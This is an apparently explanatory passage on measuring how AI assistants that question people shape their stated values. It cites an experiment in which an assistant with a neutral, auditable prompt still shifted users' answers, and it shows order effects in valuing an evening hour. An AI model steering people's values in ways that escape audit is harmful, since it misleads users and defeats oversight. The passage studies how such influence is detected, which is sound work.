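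n = 2 × (2.8 × 1,000 ÷ 50)² ≈ 6,300 people in each group

A facilitator who ran 20 conferences a year would never collect that many answers. A popular assistant might do so in a day.

The best argument for letting an assistant ask the questions is that its instructions can be audited, but reading them would not have been enough in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Their prompt named no values and forbade recommendations, so an auditor would probably have approved it. The researchers found the shift only by measuring people and comparing them with a group that had no conversation.

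Randomly varying the questions has a similar limitation. It reveals differences between versions, but not an influence that every version shares. To detect a shared influence, the company would also need to have some users answer a plain questionnaire or talk with a human analyst. It would have to publish the results too, because only the company can run this test on its own users.

A difference between versions also doesn't show which version is right. If people who hear about pay first value an evening hour at $1,900 on average and the others at $2,300, the woman could get either figure. The assistant can at least tell her this, ask her in both orders a few days apart, and point out that the two figures would lead her to different jobs.
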